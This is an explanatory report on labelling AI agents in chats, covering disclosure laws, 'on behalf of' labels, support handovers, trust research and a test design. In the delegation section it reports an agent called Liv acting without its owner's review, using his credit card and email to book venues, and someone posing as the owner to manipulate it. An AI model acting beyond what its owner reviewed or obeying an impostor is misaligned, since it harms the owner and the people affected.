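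On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). The law keeps the notice for people who would otherwise be misled, but replaces SB 243's special duties towards known minors with new ones that start on 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies must then tell children that they are talking to an AI, repeat this periodically in long conversations, and take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human. By default, a child will be able to chat for only one hour at a time and two hours a day.

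The deletion has no start date, and California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January. The requirement to remind minors every three hours therefore still applies in December 2026 but apparently ends when the year does. For the first six months of 2027, neither of these California laws will require any periodic reminder for children. A company that already sends these reminders would be wise to continue.

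The law firm ZwillGen says Maine has a notice requirement similar to California's, and also lists Colorado and Utah. These rules depend on whether a reasonable person would mistake the AI for a human, which operators have to judge for themselves. Under New York's rule, operators only have to track how much time has passed.

### Seven hours on Saturday, then Sunday morning

Suppose Maya talks to Juno, a companion agent in her messaging app, from 10am to 5pm on a Saturday in December 2026. She returns at 8am on Sunday. The disclosures she must see depend on her age and where she lives.

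| Maya's situation | Saturday, 10am to 5pm | Sunday, 8am |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A notice at 10am that Juno is an AI, and probably reminders, at intervals the provider chooses | A notice at the start of the new session, on the safer reading of the guidelines |
| New York | Notices at 10am, 1pm and 4pm that she isn't communicating with a human | The same notice again |
| California, adult | A notice if a reasonable person would take Juno for a human, with no set interval | The same test |
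| California, known minor | A disclosure that Juno is an AI, then reminders at 1pm and 4pm to take a break and that Juno isn't human | No reminder due until 11am |
| Maine | A notice if a reasonable person would take Juno for a human | The same test |

If Maya were a child in California after 1 July 2027, the default settings would end her session at 11am. She could talk to Juno for one more hour that day unless a parent had changed the limits.

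New York's rule looks the strictest here, but its effect depends on what counts as one interaction, and the section on notifications doesn't specify how long a break has to be before a new one begins. Suppose Maya stops for lunch at 12.30 and for a walk at 3. If the operator counts each return as a new interaction, none lasts three hours, and she has already had the day's opening notice. She would see one notice on Saturday instead of three.

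On Sunday morning, Juno might write first, and Maya's locked phone would show the name Juno and the words "Morning! Did you sleep better?" If the app puts its notice that Juno is an AI only inside the chat, she reads a friendly message that seems to come from a person before she sees the notice. A cautious designer would also put the label in the phone notification.

Later that day, Maya tells her sister that "someone" said her headaches were probably caused by stress. Maya saw every notice the day before and would correctly say what Juno was if asked. But she has forgotten that this advice came from Juno, and her sister knows even less about its source. None of these rules requires a notice that would remind Maya.

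Maya also has less protection if Juno's maker sells it mainly as a scheduling tool. New York's exclusions might then apply, even if she spends all seven hours talking about her divorce. In the EU, she would still get the opening notice and a truthful answer if she asked.

A designer could address several of these problems by sending notices at certain events as well as at set times. Maya is more likely to have lost track of what Juno is after a night away than in the middle of a conversation at 1pm, so her return on Sunday is a good time for a reminder. Other good times are when somebody new joins a group, when a person takes over from the agent, and when the agent is about to give advice that the user may act on or repeat. No experiment has tested this schedule, and an operator in New York would still have to send notices every three hours.

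## Messages an agent sends in a person's name

If a person and an agent share an account, a label on the account can't show which of them wrote a message. Suppose Ana lets an AI assistant answer her messages while she is at work. A message from her account reads, "Sorry, can't do Friday after all! Next week?" Ana may have typed it, approved the assistant's draft, told the assistant to cancel dinner, or known nothing about it.

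A person who receives a message that an agent sent in someone else's name may want to know who wrote it, who authorised it, and whether anybody read it before it was sent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 classification of agent failures, calls confusion of this kind "unclear agent role". As agents become more autonomous, they handle more information before it reaches anyone, so people find it harder to tell where it came from and whether someone checked it.

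The table covers four common cases. The cues in the last column are suggestions.

| Case | Who wrote it | Who authorised it | Who read it first | Cue on the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant replies for its owner | The agent | The owner, perhaps only in general terms | Possibly nobody | "Sent by an AI agent on behalf of Ana, not reviewed" |
| A business chat passes between an agent and an employee | Either of them | The business | The employee, for their own messages | The employee's name or "AI agent" |
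| A person approves a draft | The agent, perhaps with the person's edits | The person | The person, unless they just clicked "send" | "Drafted with AI, sent by Ana" |
| A userbot posts from an ordinary account | The agent or the account holder | Whoever runs the account | Possibly nobody | Whatever the operator adds, such as a prefix |

### Acting on someone's behalf

Slack asks developers to label an agent's actions "on behalf of [user]", so that recipients know a person authorised the action but an agent performed it. If the user hasn't reviewed what the agent created, Slack also wants it visibly marked as unreviewed. In its example, an agent called Tiny creates a canvas (a shared document) with a line at the top explaining that AI generated it and nobody has reviewed it yet. Users should also have a page where they can check what an agent has done in their name.

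A message may need both marks, because "on behalf of Ana" doesn't show whether Ana has seen the text or how specific her permission was. She may have asked for this message, or given the assistant a general instruction months ago.

Borges and Gill use the term "delegation legibility" for whether others can tell when an agent is acting for its owner. People in group chats with Borges's agent, Liv, couldn't tell whether Borges had just asked for a message, Liv was following a standing instruction, or it had acted without any instruction. Borges told one group that Liv had organised lunches "completely independently", including the venues, reservations and guests. Liv replied that it had a credit card and access to Gmail, and "the rest was natural consequence". Another time, Borges told Liv to "figure this one out with the crew", and it booked a restaurant without Borges reviewing the choice.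 A friend who disliked the restaurant would not have known whether Borges had picked it.

This uncertainty gives the owner an excuse, which Borges and Gill phrase as "Oh, that was Liv, not me". The excuse might work. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes an experiment in which people tended to blame the AI when an AI-assisted conversation went badly.

Someone can also pose as the owner. One group member pretended to be Borges and tried several tricks to get Liv to act, until Liv checked the message's metadata. Without that check, Liv could have followed an impostor's orders and announced the result as usual. A platform should therefore base an "on behalf of" label on the account that gave the instruction, not on what the agent writes about itself.

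Borges and Gill want the people affected by an agent's action to be able to see which kind of instruction led to it. Few people would want to read this on every message, but an app could show it when they tap the label.

### One agent under two names

Gumloop, a service for building agents, lets a company give an agent its own name and logo in Slack. Gumloop's *Why Doesn't My Custom Slack App Identity Appear on Triggered Messages?* (2026) explains that these appear only when somebody mentions the agent, for example by typing "@SalesAssistant". If an automatic trigger or a workflow starts the agent, its message comes from the generic Gumloop bot. Mentions go through the company's own Slack app, while triggers and workflows use Gumloop's standard connection, which can't apply the custom name.

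A colleague who asks SalesAssistant a question and later sees an alert from Gumloop could easily think these are two agents. If the company has five agents, all their automatic messages appear under the same name, so nobody can tell which agent sent each one.

The two names happen to show whether somebody had just asked for the message, which Liv's groups couldn't see. But this only helps people who know how Gumloop works. It would be clearer to keep one name and add "requested by Tom" or "sent automatically".

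### Userbots on WhatsApp and Viber

When Chou and colleagues studied WhatsApp and Viber, neither had an official way to add a chatbot to a group, so people who wanted one had to use a userbot. The platform treats a userbot as an ordinary user account, so it carries no bot label and has the same access to messages and member lists as any other member.

Userbots generally break both platforms' terms of service, but open-source tools make them easy to build. WhatsApp tries to detect and ban them, and has warned that it may take legal action over automated or bulk messaging.

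A person and software can also take turns using one account. Before Liv got its own number, it posted in its first group through Borges's account, with a prefix to mark its messages. A prefix is a useful cue because it stays in the message when someone scrolls back. But it is only text, so Borges could have typed it and the software could have left it out. The separate number made it easier to tell Liv from Borges, but no easier to tell that Liv was a machine.

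A ban on userbots may discourage operators from disclosing them. Chou and colleagues point out that how easily others can detect a userbot depends largely on how much it reveals its automated behaviour. An operator who marks every message may therefore be more likely to lose the account than one whose agent imitates a person. Platforms could reduce this problem by letting operators register labelled agents for groups, while still banning unregistered ones.

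### A support chat that changes hands twice

Customers of the furniture shop need to know whether they are writing to the owner, an employee or an agent. Meta (2025) promises customers that its AI's responses in business chats will carry the label "generated by AI".

The platform has the information it needs to show each change. When a business's software takes control of a conversation, it automatically receives a notice identifying the program that had control before, according to Meta's *messaging_handovers Webhook Event Reference*. Zernio, which provides business messaging software, also receives the agent's replies with a tag identifying their source.

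According to Zernio's documentation, the business takes over from the agent by sending any message. The agent hands the conversation to the business when it is unsure or the customer asks for a person, and sends a message the business has set in advance. It also hands over when the business reaches its spending limit, a reason the customer is unlikely to guess. WhatsApp Business suggests that owners let the agent answer common questions and "jump in when it's time to close a sale".

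Suppose a customer called Leo writes to the shop on Thursday evening because his new sofa has a cracked leg. The agent apologises and offers a repair, but Leo wants a refund, so the agent passes him to the staff. Priya, an employee, agrees to the refund on Friday morning and hands the chat back to the agent to arrange collection.

| Time | Who is answering | What Leo could get wrong | Cue needed |
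|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 7pm | The agent | Thinking that the owner is writing | "AI agent" on each message |
| Thursday, 7.05pm | Nobody yet | Thinking that an employee is reading his messages | "Waiting for a member of staff" |
| Friday, 9.10am | Priya | Thinking that the refund is only an AI's suggestion | "Priya has joined", and her name on each message |
| Friday, 9.30am | The agent | Thinking that Priya is still there | "Priya has left and an AI agent is answering", and "AI agent" on each message |

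The agent's handover message isn't enough at the first change, because it goes out before Priya arrives. If Leo writes at 8pm that the broken leg has injured his daughter, he may assume someone at the shop now knows. The app should announce Priya only when she starts to answer. She should also tell Leo whether she has read the earlier messages and whether the agent's offer of a repair still stands.

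Leo is more likely to miss the second change. He has just been talking to Priya and has no reason to think she has left. He might tell the agent something meant only for her, or mistake its answer about compensation for her decision. A line between the messages marks the change as it happens, and labels on the messages help if he reads them later or sees them in a notification.

### Drafts that a person approved

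Priya could also have sent Leo an AI draft from WhatsApp's "Suggestions" mode. If she checked it first, her name still correctly shows who made the decision. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, a 2026 paper on schools, makes a similar point about AI-assisted feedback to students and messages to parents. The teacher speaks for the school and is accountable for the assessment in the message.

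People can approve a message without reading it. Slack recommends that an agent show a preview and get explicit confirmation before it sends anything, but warns that asking too often trains users to click without reading. If Ana's assistant asks her to approve forty replies a day, she will probably stop reading them. An app can record that she clicked or edited the text, but not how carefully she read it, so "sent by Ana" is a safer label than "reviewed by Ana".

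Leo may not care who drafted a message about collecting a sofa. Ana's friend may care a great deal who wrote an apology.

### How people judge the sender

People judge a sender much less favourably when they know that AI wrote the message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had generated all the emails, but the researchers told participants different things about who had written them. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into a standardised score.

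| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it all | −0.94 |

Participants rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations higher when they knew that Alex had written the email than when they knew that Alex had used AI, which is a very large difference. When nobody mentioned AI, they rated Alex about as highly as when they knew that Alex had written the email.

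Zhu and Molnar used the scores to estimate how strongly people suspected AI. They assumed that someone unsure who wrote a message forms an impression between the two certain cases, weighted by the probability p that AI wrote it:

p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 − (−0.94)) ≈ 0.19

People who knew AI was a possibility therefore judged Alex as if there were a 19 per cent chance that a chatbot had written the email. For those who heard nothing about AI, the same calculation gives roughly zero, with an upper confidence limit of about 6 per cent.

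Zhu and Molnar find this lack of suspicion striking because 46 per cent of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That figure is the share of people who had done so at least once, including those who only edited, and not the share of messages. An estimate of 19 per cent for emails written entirely by AI could well be too high, but ignoring the possibility of AI use altogether is harder to justify.

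A second experiment, with 654 people, had the same result for text messages, a social media post and a dating profile (Dolan, 2026, *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*). Participants penalised known AI use because they thought that the sender had made less mental effort and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. People who often used AI to write messages were no more suspicious of others. Both experiments used imagined situations and messages written entirely by AI, so the penalty may be smaller in real conversations or for light editing.

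In an experiment with 208 people, participants were less satisfied with a friendship when the friend had used AI to write a message, according to The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships*. ScienceBlog reports that they also objected to help from another person, because they wanted the friend to make the effort.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, a 2025 experiment with 261 people, found that disclosing AI authorship harmed readers' perceptions most in social and emotional writing, and less when readers could still see human effort. However, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no such harm.

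Senders have good reason not to disclose that they used AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that disclosure reduced trust in all 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which had more than 5,000 participants. Few people are likely to label their personal messages voluntarily, so the platform has to do it.

### Whether suspicion spreads to a person's own messages

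People can lose readers' trust over messages they wrote themselves. In Jakesch's experiment with Airbnb profiles, readers who expected a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles trusted the "AI-written" ones less, even though humans had written every profile, as Mitrevska and colleagues explain.

People in live conversation are often wrong when they suspect a partner of using AI-suggested replies. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text. The researchers randomly gave some of them "smart replies", short suggested responses that a user can send with one tap. Participants' guesses about how much their partner had used these replies were only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22).

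Participants rated partners as less cooperative the more they suspected them of using smart replies, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. Actual use made partners seem more cooperative, probably because the suggested replies tended to be positive. Suspicion may therefore have lowered the ratings of people who wrote everything themselves. But the link between suspicion and low ratings is a correlation, and people may be quicker to suspect a partner they dislike.

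*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the sympathetic replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with these "human" replies found them less empathic and supportive.

None of these experiments tested what happens when one person sends both labelled AI messages and unlabelled messages of their own. The labels might remind readers that the person uses AI and make them doubt the unlabelled messages. Or the labels might make those messages seem more genuine, as Pawelczyk and colleagues found with photographs.

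A general notice on Ana's profile that she "sometimes uses an AI assistant" would probably be worse for her than labels on the assistant's messages. Zhu and Molnar's participants who knew only that AI might have written Alex's email thought less of Alex. Ana's friends would be in much the same position, and might give her less credit for an apology she had typed herself.

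## Testing whether users keep track of who is a machine

Many of the design choices above, such as labelling every message or announcing each handover, rest partly on judgment, so a designer has to test whether they work in a particular channel. The best models for such a test come from research on web browsers, which use several marks to show who runs a website. Like a BOT label, these marks sit beside the content and help only people who look at and understand them.

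### What tests of browser marks found

A padlock in the address bar shows that the browser has a secure connection (HTTPS) to the address displayed there. In early 2019, most major browsers also showed the legal name of any company that had passed a stricter check. In an experiment described in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), Google's Chrome browser hid this name from 1 per cent of its users for two weeks. Another 1 per cent served as a comparison group, and each group had millions of users.

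People who couldn't see the company name submitted forms, filled in card details and downloaded files about as often as people who could. They made somewhat fewer visits to one of the 20 sites the researchers examined separately. People who could see the name opened the browser's site information box far more often (on 0.25 per cent of page loads, compared with 0.02 per cent). This may have been because the name gave them more to click on by accident.

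The Chrome experiment changed one cue and recorded what people did during their ordinary browsing. It couldn't show what they believed, since someone may know whose site they are on without reading the company's name.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues watched 67 customers of one bank do routine tasks online. When the researchers hid the HTTPS marks, all 63 customers whose responses they could verify still entered their passwords. They then removed a picture that each customer had chosen. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it, but 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts logged in anyway. Only a full-page warning stopped many of them, with 14 of 22 refusing to go on. The warning always came last, so earlier clues may have added to its effect.

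People evidently pay little attention to a missing mark, so if a channel marked only its human members, users would probably fail to keep track of which members are agents, even if they had all read the rules.

A mark can also give people false reassurance. In an experiment with 266 people, Ma, Reynolds and colleagues found that 72 per cent clicked on links to fraudulent sites that used HTTPS, compared with 60 per cent when the sites didn't. A test of a messaging channel should therefore include an agent with a misleading cue, such as a check mark on the business account it answers from.

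### The procedure

1. Build a realistic inbox. It needs old conversations as well as new ones, live replies from both people and agents, and a group containing an agent that reads everything but seldom posts.
2. Give participants a task unrelated to identity, such as arranging a weekend trip with six correspondents.
3. When they have finished, close the inbox and ask who was a machine.
4. Ask again after a week.
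5. Randomly assign participants to versions of the inbox that differ in one cue, and compare the results.

The people in the inbox should write their own replies, because scripted ones might make them seem like machines. Unless names are the cue under test, each name should belong to an agent for some participants and to a person for others. Otherwise, participants may be guessing that Kevin is a person because the name sounds human.

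In *Understanding the Viability of Gmail's Origin Indicator for Identifying the Sender*, Liu, Sun and colleagues show how to build a convincing test inbox. They copied Gmail's website, told 180 Gmail users that the study was about how easy the site was to use, and asked them to find and read an email from a bank. The copy recorded clicks without exposing anyone's real account.

Participants have less to lose in a test copy of the product than in their own inbox, so they may behave differently. In Schechter's experiment, 63 per cent of participants playing an invented bank customer entered a password despite the full-page warning, compared with 36 per cent of those using their own accounts. A bonus for completing the trip correctly would give participants some reason to care, but the designer should still check the best-performing version in the live product.

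Changing only one cue at a time can be difficult. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues compared the small light beside a laptop's webcam with a red camera symbol that flashed across the screen. Far more people noticed the symbol, but it differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the researchers couldn't tell which change had helped. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which everyone talked to the same chatbot and only the banner above the chat differed.

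The first questionnaire can affect answers to the second, because people who have just answered questions about machines will probably think about them all week. One solution is to give half the participants only the second questionnaire, at the end of the week. Their invitation can mention a later questionnaire about messaging without saying that it concerns machines.

Researchers hide the purpose of this test from participants, some of whom will mistake an agent for a person. Schechter and colleagues had a rule that they would deceive people only by making them feel less safe than they were. A test of unmarked agents can't follow that rule, so researchers should keep the stakes low, explain everything afterwards and let people withdraw their data, as Liu and colleagues did.

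### What to measure

| Step | What to ask | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | "Who or what could read the messages in the trip group?", then a list that includes some false answers | The share who name the agent unprompted, and the shares who pick it and the false answers from the list |
| Classifying | "Was this a person, an AI agent, or are you not sure?", for each correspondent | Hit rate, false alarm rate, d′ and the share of "not sure" answers |
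| Remembering | The same question a week later, and "Who told you when the train leaves?" | The same figures, plus the share of correct first answers that are still correct |

The question about each correspondent should show the name and picture without the machine label. Otherwise, participants can read the answer off the screen instead of remembering it. A separate question with the label visible shows whether they understand the label.

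How many people appear to notice a cue depends heavily on how the researcher asks. Portnoff and colleagues had 98 people read, write, play a game or watch a video, and switched on the webcam for ten seconds without warning. Asked afterwards whether anything unexpected had happened, 27.6 per cent mentioned the webcam or its light. Given a list that also included four events that hadn't happened, such as the computer rebooting, 44.9 per cent picked the light. In the recordings, 48.9 per cent looked towards the camera. During a paper task in front of the same laptop, at most about 5 per cent noticed by any of these measures.

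Asking users whether they saw a label is a poor test because people can see a label and learn nothing from it. Gmail adds "via" and a second web address when the server that delivered an email doesn't match the apparent sender. Of Liu's 120 participants whose email carried this mark, 89 per cent said they had seen it, but only 14 per cent had mentioned it when explaining how they knew who the sender was. In one group, whose email appeared to come from Chase Bank "via r1xaz.xyz", 85 per cent named the bank as the sender, most of them very confidently. The group was also about as willing to click the button in the email as people who saw no mark.

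Some people also remember a label that wasn't there, as nearly a third of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled group did. Questions about the label should come last because they can change people's later answers. After Liu and colleagues asked what "via" meant, some participants decided that the email was probably a scam.

A more prominent mark isn't necessarily clearer. Portnoff's red symbol raised the share of people who noticed something during the computer task from 40.5 to 93.2 per cent. However, only 25.0 per cent of those shown the symbol reported that the webcam had started recording, compared with 37.8 per cent of those who had only the light. That difference could be due to chance. A huge BOT label could also attract attention without helping anyone who doesn't know what a bot is.

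Researchers should record participants' behaviour as well as their answers. Kelley and Bertenthal (2015), in *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web*, note that even people who know about browser security marks sometimes ignore them. A test could require participants to tell one human correspondent, in confidence, about an invented medical condition. Participants who tell an agent instead may have lost track of who is a machine.

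The task should also be long enough for people to settle into it, because a two-minute test may catch them when they are most attentive. Whalen and Inkpen (2005), in *Gathering evidence*, tracked people's eyes as they used websites and found that they stopped looking for security information after signing in.

### Keeping the purpose hidden

People do better on a test when they know what it measures. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people each sorted 50 emails. The researchers told half the participants that the study was about phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving something away. The informed half took longer and were better at telling phishing emails from real ones.

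They had become better at detection, not just more suspicious of every email. Because d′ corrects for extra suspicion but not for better detection, a warning would make d′ too high as well.

A vague warning may have less effect. Schechter and colleagues told some role players that the customer they were playing worried about password security, but these players were no more careful than the others. The students in the Thanksgiving discussions knew that AI agents might take part but couldn't tell whether their thread contained any. An invitation to "help us test our AI labels" is much more specific than either warning.

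Telling participants that the inbox contains machines would spoil any measure of whether they notice them on their own, even if the warning didn't improve classification. Thompson and colleagues similarly treat their survey results as an upper limit, because they asked people how comfortable they felt logging in to a page, a question nobody asks in ordinary browsing.

### Older users and people with cognitive impairment

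Most tests of browser and email marks reveal little about the people a mistake could harm most. Only one of Schechter's 67 participants was over 60, and two of Liu's 180 were over 65. Neither study included many people like Bue, who was 76, had periods of confusion, and died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot.

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. If 90 per cent of users recognise nine in ten agents and the other 10 per cent recognise only three in ten, the overall hit rate is still 0.84. The report therefore needs to give separate results for older users and for people with cognitive impairment. The two groups need to stay separate because many older people have no impairment and some younger people do.

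Online surveys often discard participants who answer carelessly. Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) warn in *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* that this can exclude people who belong in research where attention affects the result. Someone who misses a trick question may also miss a small grey label marking an account as an AI agent. Researchers should at least publish the results both with and without these participants.

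Online panels are unlikely to supply enough people with cognitive impairment, so designers may have to recruit through memory clinics, stroke groups and carers' organisations. Participants may need a shorter session and help giving consent, but a carer shouldn't answer for them. Participants should use their own phones where possible, because large text settings can push a label off the screen.

A small number of older participants isn't enough to estimate their hit rate precisely. With 20 people judging two agents each, a measured hit rate of 0.60 would have a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points.

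### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A company tests two versions of an inbox, with 200 users each. Every user classifies two agents and four people as "machine" or "person". Version A identifies each agent in a notice at the start of the chat, and Version B puts a label on every message.

| | Version A: opening notice | Version B: label on every message |
|---|---|---|
| Agents called machines | 240 of 400 (0.60) | 360 of 400 (0.90) |
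| People called machines | 80 of 800 (0.10) | 120 of 800 (0.15) |
| d′ | 1.53 | 2.32 |
| "Machine" verdicts that are right in the test | 75% | 75% |
| "Machine" verdicts that are right if one correspondent in 20 is an agent | 24% | 24% |
| "Person" verdicts that are wrong if one correspondent in 20 is an agent | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The values of d′ come from the formula used earlier for Yan's experiment:

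Version A: z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.253 + 1.282 = 1.53

Version B: z(0.90) − z(0.15) = 1.282 + 1.036 = 2.32

Version B's users are clearly better at telling agents from people, but when they call a correspondent a machine, they are no more likely than Version A's users to be right. Suppose 100 of 2,000 correspondents are agents. Version A's users would call 60 of the agents and 190 of the 1,900 people machines, so 60 of their 250 "machine" verdicts (24 per cent) would be right. Version B's users would call 90 of the agents and 285 of the people machines, so 90 of their 375 verdicts (also 24 per cent) would be right.

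The shares are equal because Version B raises the hit rate and the false alarm rate by the same factor, 1.5. In both versions, users are six times as likely to call an agent a machine as they are to call a person one. Before any verdict, the odds that a correspondent is an agent are 1 to 19. A "machine" verdict multiplies those odds by six:

1/19 × 6 = 6/19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24 per cent

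The same verdicts are right 75 per cent of the time in the test only because a third of the correspondents are agents. If a company published that figure, it would be very misleading about an inbox where agents are rare.

Version B's advantage is that its users would mistake only 10 of the 100 agents for people, compared with 40 for Version A's users. This makes it better if the main danger is that someone confides in a machine, but its users would also mistake 95 more people for machines. For half of Version B's "machine" verdicts to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 15 per cent to just under 5 per cent.

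Users gave these verdicts from memory, with the labels hidden. In the live inbox, Version B users who are unsure about a correspondent can check the label, and should then do much better than 24 per cent.

### How many users to test

A smaller difference between versions takes more users to detect. Suppose the designer wants to tell a hit rate of 0.60 from one of 0.70. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference in either direction when none exists, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula represent those two requirements:

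n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 353

Each version therefore needs about 353 independent judgments of agents. Two judgments by the same user aren't independent, because someone who spots one agent is more likely to spot the other. If the two judgments have a correlation of 0.3, the total has to rise by a factor of 1 + 0.3:

353 × 1.3 / 2 ≈ 230 users per version

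In the invented test, 200 users per version are more than enough to detect a gap of 30 points but slightly too few to detect one of 10. If a quarter of users don't answer the second questionnaire, the company needs to start with about 307 per version to have 230 left after a week. It also needs a separate sample of participants to question only after a week.

Subtler effects take far more participants to detect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* recruited 700 people for each of its four versions in order to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations.

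Participants who share a group chat also influence one another's judgments, so the analysis has to account for this, as Yan and colleagues did for their 471 groups. The number of agents matters too, because if 230 users all judge the same two, the result shows how well people recognise those two and could be quite different for a third with another style.

### Signs of failure in a live product

Once a channel is in use, some failures will show up in what people write:

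- Users ask an agent whether it is real or whether they are talking to a person.
- Users ask the same of people, or report them as bots.
- Users invite an agent to meet, or ask it to keep something from its operator.
- Customers keep addressing an employee who has handed the chat back to an agent.
- Group members ask who an agent is weeks after it joined.
- Users complain that they thought they had been writing to a person.

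None of these signs is conclusive. People joke with agents they know to be machines, and a new label may prompt questions by making people think about the subject. If users ask fewer questions, they may now recognise the agent, or they may find it so convincing that they no longer wonder whether it is a machine. Users who are confident but wrong give no sign of it until something surprises them.

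An audit therefore has to include conversations in which nothing seems wrong. The operator can randomly sample conversations from users who have agreed to it and have two reviewers mark the signs independently, without knowing which version of the interface each user saw. Reporting the number of signs per 1,000 conversations lets the operator compare versions and months. The reviewers should also check every answer to "Are you human?" Any agent that claims to be a person needs fixing at once, even if such answers are rare.

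The most useful check is to ask a random sample of users a short question soon after a conversation: "Was the last message you received here written by a person or an AI agent, or are you not sure?" If the platform records which messages came from software, it can score the answers automatically. The sample must include users who were writing to humans, so that the check can also measure the false alarm rate, which is how often users mistake a person for an agent. Unlike a laboratory test, this check reflects the real proportion of agents among the users' correspondents. No user should get the question often, because it also reminds them that they might be writing to an agent.

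A platform with many users can then run an experiment like Chrome's, changing one cue for 1 per cent of them and asking both groups this question. Adding a cue is safer than removing one, and in the EU both versions still need the notice the AI Act requires. Operators should repeat the audit whenever they change the agent's model or writing style, because users may have recognised the old agent by traits the new one lacks.
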